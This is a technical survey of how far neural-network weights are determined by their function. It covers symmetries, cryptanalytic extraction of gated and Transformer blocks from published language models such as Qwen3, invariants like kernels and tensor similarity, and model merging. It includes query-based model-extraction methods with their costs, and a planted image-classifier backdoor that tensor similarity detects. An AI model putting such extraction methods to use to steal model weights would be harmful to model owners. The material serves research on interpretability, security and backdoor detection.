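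- Every neuron switches on or off somewhere in the interior of the set of values that reach its layer from $\Omega$.
- Wherever a neuron switches, the change affects the output.
- The boundaries that later layers create never cover a complete hyperplane within that set, so they can't pass for a neuron of this layer.

Two simple examples show how recovery can fail when the conditions don't hold. The function $\max(0,x+a)-a$ equals $x$ for all inputs above 1 and any positive $a$, so tests on those inputs can't determine $a$. In the second example, three neurons with two inputs have the weights (0, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), and the network outputs the sum of the neurons. Negating all six weights doesn't change the output, because $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$, where $z$ is a neuron's weighted sum of inputs, and the three values of $z$ always add up to zero. At the input (3, 1), both versions give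 4. This layer is wider than its input, which violates the first condition.

The theorem also needs agreement on a set with an interior, and no finite list of test inputs has one.

### Training oversized students

Weights can also be recovered by training, which doesn't depend on boundaries and so can work for smooth activation functions too. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, train several students wider than the teacher. A student of the teacher's size usually gets stuck at a high loss, while a wider one trains more easily but ends up with surplus neurons. To find the surplus neurons, they group the neurons of all the students by their input weights. Neurons that copy a teacher neuron recur across students, whereas the input weights of surplus neurons point in different directions in each student. They then build the reconstructed layer from one neuron in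 each consistent group.

This works because a student with zero loss must contain every teacher neuron's input weights at least once, up to a sign or scale that depends on the activation function. The student can split a neuron with output weight 5 into two copies with output weights 2 and 3, but both copies have the teacher's input weights. For suitable activation functions, the linear independence that Albertini and Sontag used holds too, so no combination of other neurons can replace a missing one.

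Martinelli and colleagues tested the method on 150 artificial teachers that they designed to be difficult. With students four times as wide as the teacher, they recovered 118. Of these reconstructions, 111 had the right number of neurons and the other seven had at most four too many. For one teacher with four neurons, none of 20 students of the same size reached zero loss, but all the wider students led to a correct reconstruction.

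The method also worked on small trained image classifiers. It recovered 258 hidden neurons from a 256-neuron network trained on handwritten digits, with an average cosine distance of 0.0002 between the original and recovered input weights. Its largest error in size was on a ReLU network trained on colour photographs, where it recovered about 123 neurons instead of 64. For a network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons each, it recovered four too many in the last hidden layer. Three standard pruning methods could not reach both a low error and the correct size on a digit classifier, so the comparison across students seems to matter.

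### Why purely multiplicative gates are different

The theorem behind Expand-and-Cluster does not guarantee that a gated teacher's rows can be recovered by clustering the rows of several students much larger than necessary, like those Zucchet and colleagues trained. The theorem assumes an activation function with infinitely many nonzero derivatives at zero, and a product of two linear expressions has none beyond the second.

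The memory neurons work with almost any input rows, so a student network can match the teacher's outputs without containing the teacher's rows.

Adding width can make a gate's rows non-unique, even if they are unique at the teacher's width. Suppose the teacher computes $x_1x_2$ with one row pair. A student with two pairs can compute the same product as the difference of the squares of $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$ and $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)$, and neither of its pairs matches the teacher's. So different students could learn the same function with no rows in common. The uniqueness results for gates and polynomial networks assume a fixed number of neurons, but Expand-and-Cluster relies on adding more. Training may still favour certain rows, but these results do not guarantee that a wider student will recover the teacher's.

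### Gated blocks from language models

The nonlinear function on one branch of a SwiGLU gate makes recovery easier. The whole block computes $f(x)=D\big(\text{SiLU}(Ax)\odot Bx\big)$. Since $\text{SiLU}(z)=\tfrac z2+\tfrac z2\tanh\tfrac z2$, comparing the outputs at $x$ and $-x$ separates the block into two parts:

$$\tfrac12\big(f(x)+f(-x)\big)=\tfrac12D\big(Ax\odot Bx\big),$$

$$\tfrac12\big(f(x)-f(-x)\big)=\tfrac12D\big(Ax\odot\tanh(\tfrac12Ax)\odot Bx\big).$$

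The first part is a purely multiplicative gate and has all the symmetries of such gates. The second part contains tanh, which generally determines the rows of $A$ up to sign, and the first part can then determine the signs. For the earlier rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), the block outputs 19.64 at the input (2, 1) and 0.36 at (−2, −1), so the two parts at (2, 1) are 10 and 9.64. Negating the row (1, 2) changes the first part to −10 but does not change the second.

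Shi and Fu (2026) built a recovery method on this separation in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*. They tested it on published models, so they could compare the recovered weights with the real ones afterwards. The method queried a single block with freely chosen input vectors and received the block's full output vectors. It was also given the architecture, but no gradients or internal values.

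On six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, the median relative error of the outputs was between $3.9\times10^{-8}$ and $8.8\times10^{-6}$. These recoveries covered all 3,072 hidden units and all 1,024 inputs but only 128 of the 1,024 outputs, and the block ran in 64-bit arithmetic. In each of the three matrices, 84–97% of the recovered entries were within one rounding step of the stored value.

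In four further experiments, the blocks ran in less precise arithmetic, and the median errors rose to between 0.0031 and 0.0463. None of these runs reproduced every stored weight. In the least accurate one, a Qwen layer in the 16-bit format BF16, only 2.2% of the recovered weights matched exactly. The typical gate row still pointed in almost exactly the right direction, but the worst was nearly perpendicular to the true row, so recovery failed completely for some rows despite the low median error.

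### Attention and a full Transformer block

Softmax attention with several heads can also be recovered if the outputs are exact. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, proved that the outputs on suitable inputs determine two things for each head, up to the order of the heads. These are the product of the head's key and query matrices, and its value vector, which turns an input into the head's contribution to a single output number. The outputs do not determine the separate key, query and value matrices. If two heads have the same key-query product, the outputs determine only the sum of their value vectors.

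Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered a complete Transformer block with attention, a feed-forward part, normalization and skip connections. They knew the architecture, could choose any input vectors within a size limit, and saw only the block's output at the last position. The blocks had no positional encoding, which normally gives a Transformer the position of each item in its input. All 72 runs succeeded, on blocks with up to 1,049,088 parameters.

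They again recovered a set of products. In the largest blocks, each of the eight heads has width 32. Any invertible $32\times32$ matrix can change the basis between a head's keys and queries, and another can change the basis between its values and output matrix, without affecting the outputs. Each of these blocks therefore has $8\times2\times32^2=16{,}384$ continuous degrees of freedom that the outputs cannot determine.

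The table gives relative output errors by number format. FP64, FP32 and FP16 use 64, 32 and 16 bits. TF32 multiplies with reduced precision, and BF16 has 16 bits but fewer significant digits than FP16.

| Format | Isolated gated block, median error (Shi and Fu) | Full block, largest error (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | $3.9\times10^{-8}$ to $8.8\times10^{-6}$ (Qwen) | $2.2\times10^{-15}$ |
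| FP32 | 0.0031 | $5.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| TF32 | 0.0087 | – |
| FP16 | 0.0087 | 0.0011 |
| BF16 | 0.0463 | 0.0082 |

The second column doesn't show that full blocks are easier to recover, because Zheng and colleagues used random weights, which rarely contain near-duplicate neurons, whereas Shi and Fu used trained ones. Some of the BF16 error also comes from rounding in the target. Zheng and colleagues evaluated the recovered block in 64-bit arithmetic, so even a copy with perfect weights would differ from the target.

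For the largest SwiGLU block, the method needed only about 0.26 queries per parameter. But each query returned 256 numbers, so the method used about 65 output values per parameter.

Real language models stack many such blocks. Zheng and colleagues describe a concurrent method by Lin and co-authors that handles several layers, but it uses the final vectors at all positions and has so far worked on small synthetic models at very high numerical precision.

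### Recurrent layers

No published work appears to recover the weights of a gated recurrent layer from its outputs, whether in an LSTM, a GRU, Mamba or the network that Zucchet and colleagues studied. The closest result is for recurrent networks without gates. *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extracted functionally equivalent weights for ReLU networks with up to three recurrent layers, in some cases from the predicted labels alone. Recurrence added a difficulty because the same neurons appear as both the previous state and the current state, and the recovery could give them a different order and scale in each role. The two versions had to be made to agree before the weights could work at every step. Earlier work on recurrent networks, such as *Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), trained substitute models and judged them by their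 accuracy, which is weak evidence that the weights match.

For gated linear recurrent networks, this gap probably reflects a lack of attempts more than any barrier in principle. Suppose we know that such a network computes linear self-attention with four-dimensional inputs. Subtracting the output for $x$ alone from the output for the sequence $u, x$ leaves the term that contains $u$. This term is quadratic in $u$ and linear in $x$, so ten choices of $u$, each paired with four choices of $x$, determine it. This requires 44 exact output vectors, 40 for the pairs and four for $x$ alone. By the uniqueness theorem for linear attention, these vectors almost always determine $W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ up to the shared scalar. We could then build a network of the same size that computes the same function, which is recovery up to symmetry.

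The idea behind Ho and Kalman's method can reveal decay factors even when the network has gates. For example, suppose the memory neuron in the two-neuron network from the start has a decay factor of 0.5. If we enter 1, then some zeros, then 1 again, the last output is 9 with no zeros in between, 7.5 with one and 6.75 with two. The excess over 6 halves with each added zero, which reveals the decay factor of 0.5. In larger networks, products of decay factors would appear alongside the factors themselves, and separating them would take more work.

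### Precision, noise, cost and access

Symmetry would limit recovery even with perfect measurements and unlimited computing power. The other obstacles depend on circumstances, although some of them are severe.

Rounding can cause large errors in a method that is exact in theory. Suppose the two neurons in the linear example had decay factors of 1 and 0.99 instead of 1 and 0.5. The first four responses would be 6, 5.96, 5.9204 and about 5.8812. Rounded to two decimals, they fall by exactly 0.04 at each step. From these rounded values, Ho and Kalman's method returns a system with two decay factors of 1. Its response keeps falling in a straight line and reaches zero after 150 steps, while the true response levels off at 2.

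Nonlinear networks can also be nearly equal as functions without being nearly equal in their weights, even after reordering and rescaling. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a theorem that, for most architectures, there are sequences of networks whose outputs approach zero while every set of weights that produces those outputs grows without limit. Kim and Kim prove that, for sufficiently small output errors, the error in the recovered attention parameters is at most a constant times the output error. The constant depends on the model and can be arbitrarily large when two heads are almost alike.

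In one experiment, Shi and Fu isolated the effect of output rounding by computing the block entirely in 64-bit arithmetic and rounding only its final output. The median error was 0.8% with FP32 outputs, 1.9% with FP16 and 8.0% with BF16. The BF16 run also needed a looser standard for accepting gate rows.

Rounding can also help, because it limits how the weights can be rescaled. Suppose a format keeps three significant binary digits, so that between 1 and 2 it can store only 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. If a stored row is (1.25, 1.75), multiplying it by 1.1 gives numbers that the format can't represent. Both entries remain representable only if the multiplier is a power of two, with either sign. Someone who knows the format can therefore rule out nearly all rescaled versions if the recovered numbers are accurate enough. Shi and Fu use this to choose the scale of their recovered rows. The order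 of the units remains unknown, as does any shared sign or power-of-two factor.

Weights are also hard to recover from measurements of a device's power consumption while it runs a network, an attack that Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) studied in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*. In FP16, the numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078 apart, so adding either 0.001 or 0.002 to a running sum of 8 gives 8. Different candidate weights can therefore produce identical power traces. Even in noise-free simulations, 200,000 measurements were not enough to extract a working copy of a 21-layer image classifier, and a small amount of noise could raise the number required a hundredfold. They found that extracting a copy with similar accuracy takes far fewer measurements than recovering the exact weights. Full recovery of the exact weights under realistic conditions remains an open problem.

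Recovering weights can also take a lot of computation and time. Martinelli and colleagues say their results are limited to small networks mainly because training large student networks to a very low loss takes so much computation. Shi and Fu needed between 9.9 and 28.5 million queries per block, which they estimate would take from 27 hours to 33 days at 10 to 100 milliseconds per query.

For deployed language models, access is the more immediate barrier. A public service accepts text and returns words, sometimes with probabilities. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) distinguishes five levels of output detail for classifiers alone, from the predicted label to the raw scores. Expand-and-Cluster needs at least the probabilities. The methods for gated blocks and full Transformer blocks require feeding chosen vectors into a block inside the model and reading the vectors that come out. Shi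 and Fu say that nobody has shown how to work out one block's responses from a complete model's final outputs.

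## What can be read from the weights if individual entries mean little?

Someone who already has a network's weights doesn't need to query it, but still has to separate the numbers that determine its function from those that could have been different without changing that function. The most direct way is to compute quantities that stay the same under every symmetry.

### Quantities that no symmetry changes

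In linear self-attention, we can examine the product $W_K^\top W_Q$ instead of the separate key and query matrices. The product's scale is still arbitrary, but multiplying one of its entries by an entry of $W_V$ cancels the arbitrary factor and gives a fixed value.

For a gate, the corresponding quantity is the symmetric part of each output's kernel, the weighted sum of the row pairs' outer products. Consider two gates with two inputs and one output:

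| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First row pair | (1, 0) and (5, 4) | (1, 1) and (1, 4) |
| Second row pair | (0, 2) and (0, 4) | (1, −2) and (1, 0) |
| Readout weights | 1 and 1 | 2 and 3 |

No exchange, reordering or rescaling turns one gate into the other. Their kernels are

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\0&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad 2\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\1&4\end{pmatrix}+3\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&8\\-4&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

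Averaging either one with its transpose gives

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\2&8\end{pmatrix},$$

so both gates compute $5x_1^2+4x_1x_2+8x_2^2$. At the input (1, 1), both give 17.

In the gated recurrent network, the output gate's kernel is not enough, because it changes with the basis of the hidden state. We also have to replace each hidden neuron by what it stores. The earlier student with arbitrary input rows had the weights −5, −10 and 18 in one row of its output gate. With $S=\sum xx^\top$, that row computes $S_{11}-S_{12}$. If we substitute for the other neurons too, the student's first output becomes

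$$2S_{11}x_1+2S_{11}x_2+2S_{12}x_2.$$

Every network that computes this function has these three coefficients of 2, but the −5, −10 and 18 depend on the choice of hidden neurons.

Kernels can be very large. A gate with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and 16,384 row pairs has about 201 million weights, but its symmetric kernels have 34 billion distinct entries. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, therefore compare two networks without writing out the full kernels. Their measure, tensor similarity, is a cosine similarity. For single outputs with kernels $K$ and $L$ and no constant terms, it uses the inner product

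$$\operatorname{tr}K\,\operatorname{tr}L+2\operatorname{tr}(KL),$$

which is the average product of the two outputs when the inputs are independent and normally distributed. The similarity is 1 exactly when the two functions are equal up to a positive factor. For the two gates above it is 1, while the cosine similarity of their raw weights is only 0.47.

In one experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers and then added a backdoor, so that it labelled any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The backdoor worked on 96% of marked images, and accuracy on ordinary images was still 81%. They measured how sharply each kind of similarity separated the saved copies from before and after the change:

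| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last comparison separates them best, but it requires knowing about the diamond. Tensor similarity needs no images, and it also showed which output had changed. It did not show which weights were responsible, and it works only for networks built from sums and products.

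### Eigenvectors of a kernel

A kernel with thousands of entries is still hard to interpret. Pearce and colleagues break it down into eigenvectors. They work with bilinear layers, which are purely multiplicative gates in feedforward networks, and stack the interaction matrices $B_a$ of all row pairs into a three-dimensional table. Next they choose an output direction $u$, such as the combination of products that gives the score for the digit 5. They add up the matrices with the weights $u_a$ and take the symmetric part $Q$ of the sum. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular unit eigenvectors $v_i$ give the output as

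$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2.$$

The kernel $K$ above has eigenvalues 9 and 4, with eigenvectors along (1, 2) and (2, −1). At the input (1, 1), the first eigenvector contributes 16.2 and the second 0.8, for a total of 17. Keeping only the first eigenvector would therefore give a result close to the right answer at (1, 1), but not at (2, −1), where that eigenvector contributes nothing.

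In classifiers of handwritten digits, only a few eigenvalues per digit were large, and their eigenvectors looked like pen strokes or whole digits. The leading eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

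A more demanding test used a classifier with a known rule. It had to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The decomposition had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the picture of the 1. Pearce and colleagues found it from the weights alone, but they had trained a bilinear network for the test because the method does not work on the original puzzle's network.

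They also studied a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. The output directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the model's activity as a combination of a few features. One feature became active after words like "not" and made positive words such as "good" more likely. Its kernel had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Because a difference of two squares is a product, the kernel is close to a single row pair that multiplies a signal for negation by a signal for negative sentiment. The two eigenvectors alone predicted the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this example, but in larger models, two eigenvectors gave correlations above 0.75 for most features, measured where the features were active.

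These correlations depend heavily on the autoencoder. Training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but barely changed the reconstruction error. The kernel for a given direction is exact, but the choice of direction can still depend on data and training.

#### Less regularization

Pearce and colleagues usually added random noise to the training images. Without this noise, the digit classifiers' leading eigenvectors had large entries at the edges of the image, where few digits have ink. This was a real property of the classifiers, not an artefact of the decomposition. Pearce and colleagues could make a classifier mistake other digits for a chosen digit by changing only edge pixels that fewer than 1% of the images use.

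In the earlier version, noise at every layer removed the edge patterns and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay made the eigenvectors cleaner still, but returned accuracy to its level without noise or weight decay. In the later version, weight decay mainly removed small eigenvalues and left the eigenvectors much the same. The effect of noise on the number of important eigenvalues is less clear, because noise reduces it according to the main text but increases it in the appendix's measurements.

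#### Where the method stops working

Eigenvectors need not match the rows of a gate, because eigenvectors are perpendicular and the rows may not be. For a single product $(a\cdot x)(b\cdot x)$, the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues point along the sum and the difference of the two rows after each row is scaled to length 1. In the output gate for attention, one row has weights on memory neurons and the other on query neurons, so every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue would mix the two kinds of neuron equally. A singular value decomposition of the block that connects memory neurons to query neurons keeps the two kinds separate.

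The eigenvalues also depend on the units of the inputs. If $x_2$ were a hidden neuron and we stored twice its value, the compensated kernel would have eigenvalues 5.3 and 1.7 instead of 9 and 4. Only the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues stay the same under every change of basis. The method therefore suits inputs with fixed coordinates, such as pixels, better than a recurrent network's hidden state. Even with fixed coordinates, eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue are determined only up to rotation.

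Most language models have a nonlinear function in the gate, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that no such table exists for them. Pearce and colleagues tried to convert the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama by gradually turning its SiLU into a linear function. After 400 million tokens of further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained equally long without the conversion. The eigenvectors would then describe the converted model, which no longer computes the original function. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) instead proposes a new gate function intended to perform as well as SwiGLU while keeping the useful structure in the weights.

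Later work also uses products of two linear expressions as the features of an autoencoder, as described in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025). *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) found that the input subspace these features covered was stable, although the individual features varied. Row pairs behave the same way when they can be mixed without changing the function.

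### Normal forms and alignment

We can choose one standard member of the equivalence class instead of computing an invariant. For a gate with one output, we scale every row to length 1 and move the lengths into the readout weight. We then make the first nonzero entry of each row positive, again adjusting the readout. Finally, we put the two rows within each pair in a fixed order, and then do the same for the pairs.

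For example, the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1) with readout weight 4 compute the same thing as (−6, 2) and (0.5, 1) with readout weight −4. Both sets of weights become (0.447, 0.894) and (0.949, −0.316) with readout weight 28.3.

This normal form removes only exchange, rescaling and reordering, so gates 1 and 2 above would still look different. Sorting can also be unstable. If we sort by size and two pairs have sizes 1.00 and 1.01, a little more training may reverse their order.

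When comparing two networks, it is usually safer to match their neurons directly. Averaging their weights without this matching can destroy the function they compute. For example, if a neuron in a linear recurrence has input weight 2 and output weight 3, flipping its sign changes the weights to −2 and −3. The two versions compute the same function, but averaging them sets both weights to zero.

*Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for combining networks that different robots have trained on their own data, without sharing the data. The method starts from the average of all the networks. For each robot, it adjusts a "soft" permutation, a matrix of nonnegative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1, so that mixtures of the robot's permuted network and the average perform well on that robot's data. It then rounds each soft permutation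 to a true one and computes a new average.

They report an improvement of more than 50% over other merging methods. When they merged networks repeatedly during training, a single network handled all 50 tasks of Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, about as well as a network trained on all the data together. Their first tool-use test merged feedforward networks, not recurrent ones, but results were similar for feedforward, recurrent and transformer architectures.

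The right set of transformations depends on the architecture. For linear controllers, alignment worked better with general invertible matrices than with permutations. For nonlinear networks, leaving the permutations soft made the merged network worse. Wang and colleagues ignored rescaling because the sizes of the weights generally differed by less than 1% between training runs. They also proved that, for ReLU recurrent networks whose biases are all nonzero, minimizing the sum of squared weights leaves no freedom to rescale.

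Neither approach is necessary for two minimal gated linear recurrent students of the same full-rank teacher. Their hidden states differ only by a fixed change of basis, so we can run both students on the same inputs and find the change-of-basis matrix by linear regression. If a student had surplus neurons, we would need to prune them first.

To align networks of a new type, one must first know their symmetries. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to search for them automatically and applies it to parts of pretrained transformers. Some of the transformations in the paper preserve the outputs only on a particular set of inputs.

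### Networks that agree only on the task

Two functions can agree on a finite set of inputs without being equal. For instance, $3x^2+x$ and $x^2+5x$ are both 14 at $x=2$, but at $x=1$ they are 4 and 6. Zhao and colleagues apply this to networks with one hidden layer and more hidden neurons than inputs in the batch. They change some neurons arbitrarily and adjust the output weights of the others so that the network's outputs on the batch stay the same. With $H$ hidden neurons, $n$ entries per input, $m$ outputs and $k$ inputs in the batch, this gives $(H-k)(m+n)$ continuous degrees of freedom. For 100 neurons, four entries per input, four outputs and a batch of 32, there are 544.

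A task can leave such freedom even with unlimited data if its inputs are restricted. On the one-hot inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output of a gate with kernel $K$ is just a diagonal entry of $K$. The kernels

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\2&8\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix}$$

therefore agree on both inputs, although they give 17 and 13 at (1, 1). The eigenvectors of the first point along (1, 2) and (2, −1), and those of the second along the axes. Both decompositions are exact, but the task determines neither. The recall experiment of Zucchet and colleagues also used one-hot inputs, and there the students learned functions other than attention.

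Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, looked for this kind of freedom in trained tanh networks, whose exact symmetries are normally only reorderings and sign flips. He wrote each recurrent matrix in a rotated basis in which everything below the diagonal blocks is zero. The diagonal blocks contain the eigenvalues, and the entries above them are couplings, through which one part of the state feeds into another. He split the state into a leading part, with the largest eigenvalues, and a remainder. He set one group of couplings to zero at a time, rotated the matrix back, and tested the network without retraining it.

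The first task was to store eight symbols and then reproduce them without further input. One network with 72 neurons did this perfectly, and its accuracy stayed at 1.00 after he removed the couplings within the remainder. Accuracy fell to 0.88 without the couplings within the leading part, and to 0.64 without those from the remainder to the leading part. Guessing would give 0.5. Removing the couplings within the remainder was a small change, because the remainder had only eight dimensions and therefore at most 28 couplings. A second network, built to have almost no such couplings, was unaffected by any of the removals.

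Dräger trained three 64-neuron networks on each of three other tasks. In the flip-flop task, a network has to remember the latest value of each of three switches. In sine generation, it produces a wave of a given frequency. In context-dependent integration, it adds up one of several signals depending on a cue. The table gives the error as a fraction of the target's variance, so a network that always output the mean would have an error of 1.

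| Task | Error of the full network | Increase without couplings within the remainder | Increase without couplings from remainder to leading part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Sine generation | 0.004 | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| Context-dependent integration | 0.010 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

The couplings that were unnecessary in the copying network were the most important ones in sine generation and integration. Couplings within the leading part mattered for copying but had little effect in the flip-flop and sine tasks. We therefore can't tell from a coupling's position alone whether a network needs it.

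Removing a coupling may also have no effect on performance simply because these tasks use only a few directions of the hidden state and the coupling acts on others. Dräger points out that his experiments can't distinguish this explanation from a more specific role of the couplings. He did not test LSTMs, GRUs or other gated networks.

Networks trained on the same task can differ in their mechanisms too. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions to several tasks, and the networks differed further when given inputs unlike those in training. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) deliberately produced different solutions by penalising new networks when earlier networks' activity could predict theirs. Some of these solutions did better on difficult inputs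 outside the training distribution.

An invariant of the full function also reflects the network's behaviour outside the task. That is useful when searching for a backdoor, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what the task requires. A better guide to the task's requirements is what several networks trained on it have in common. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks learned to switch between four rhythms. The group of neurons for one rhythm stayed largely separate in every training run, while how the other three rhythms shared neurons varied between runs. The separate group is therefore more likely to reflect the task, although a shared training method could also produce it in every run.
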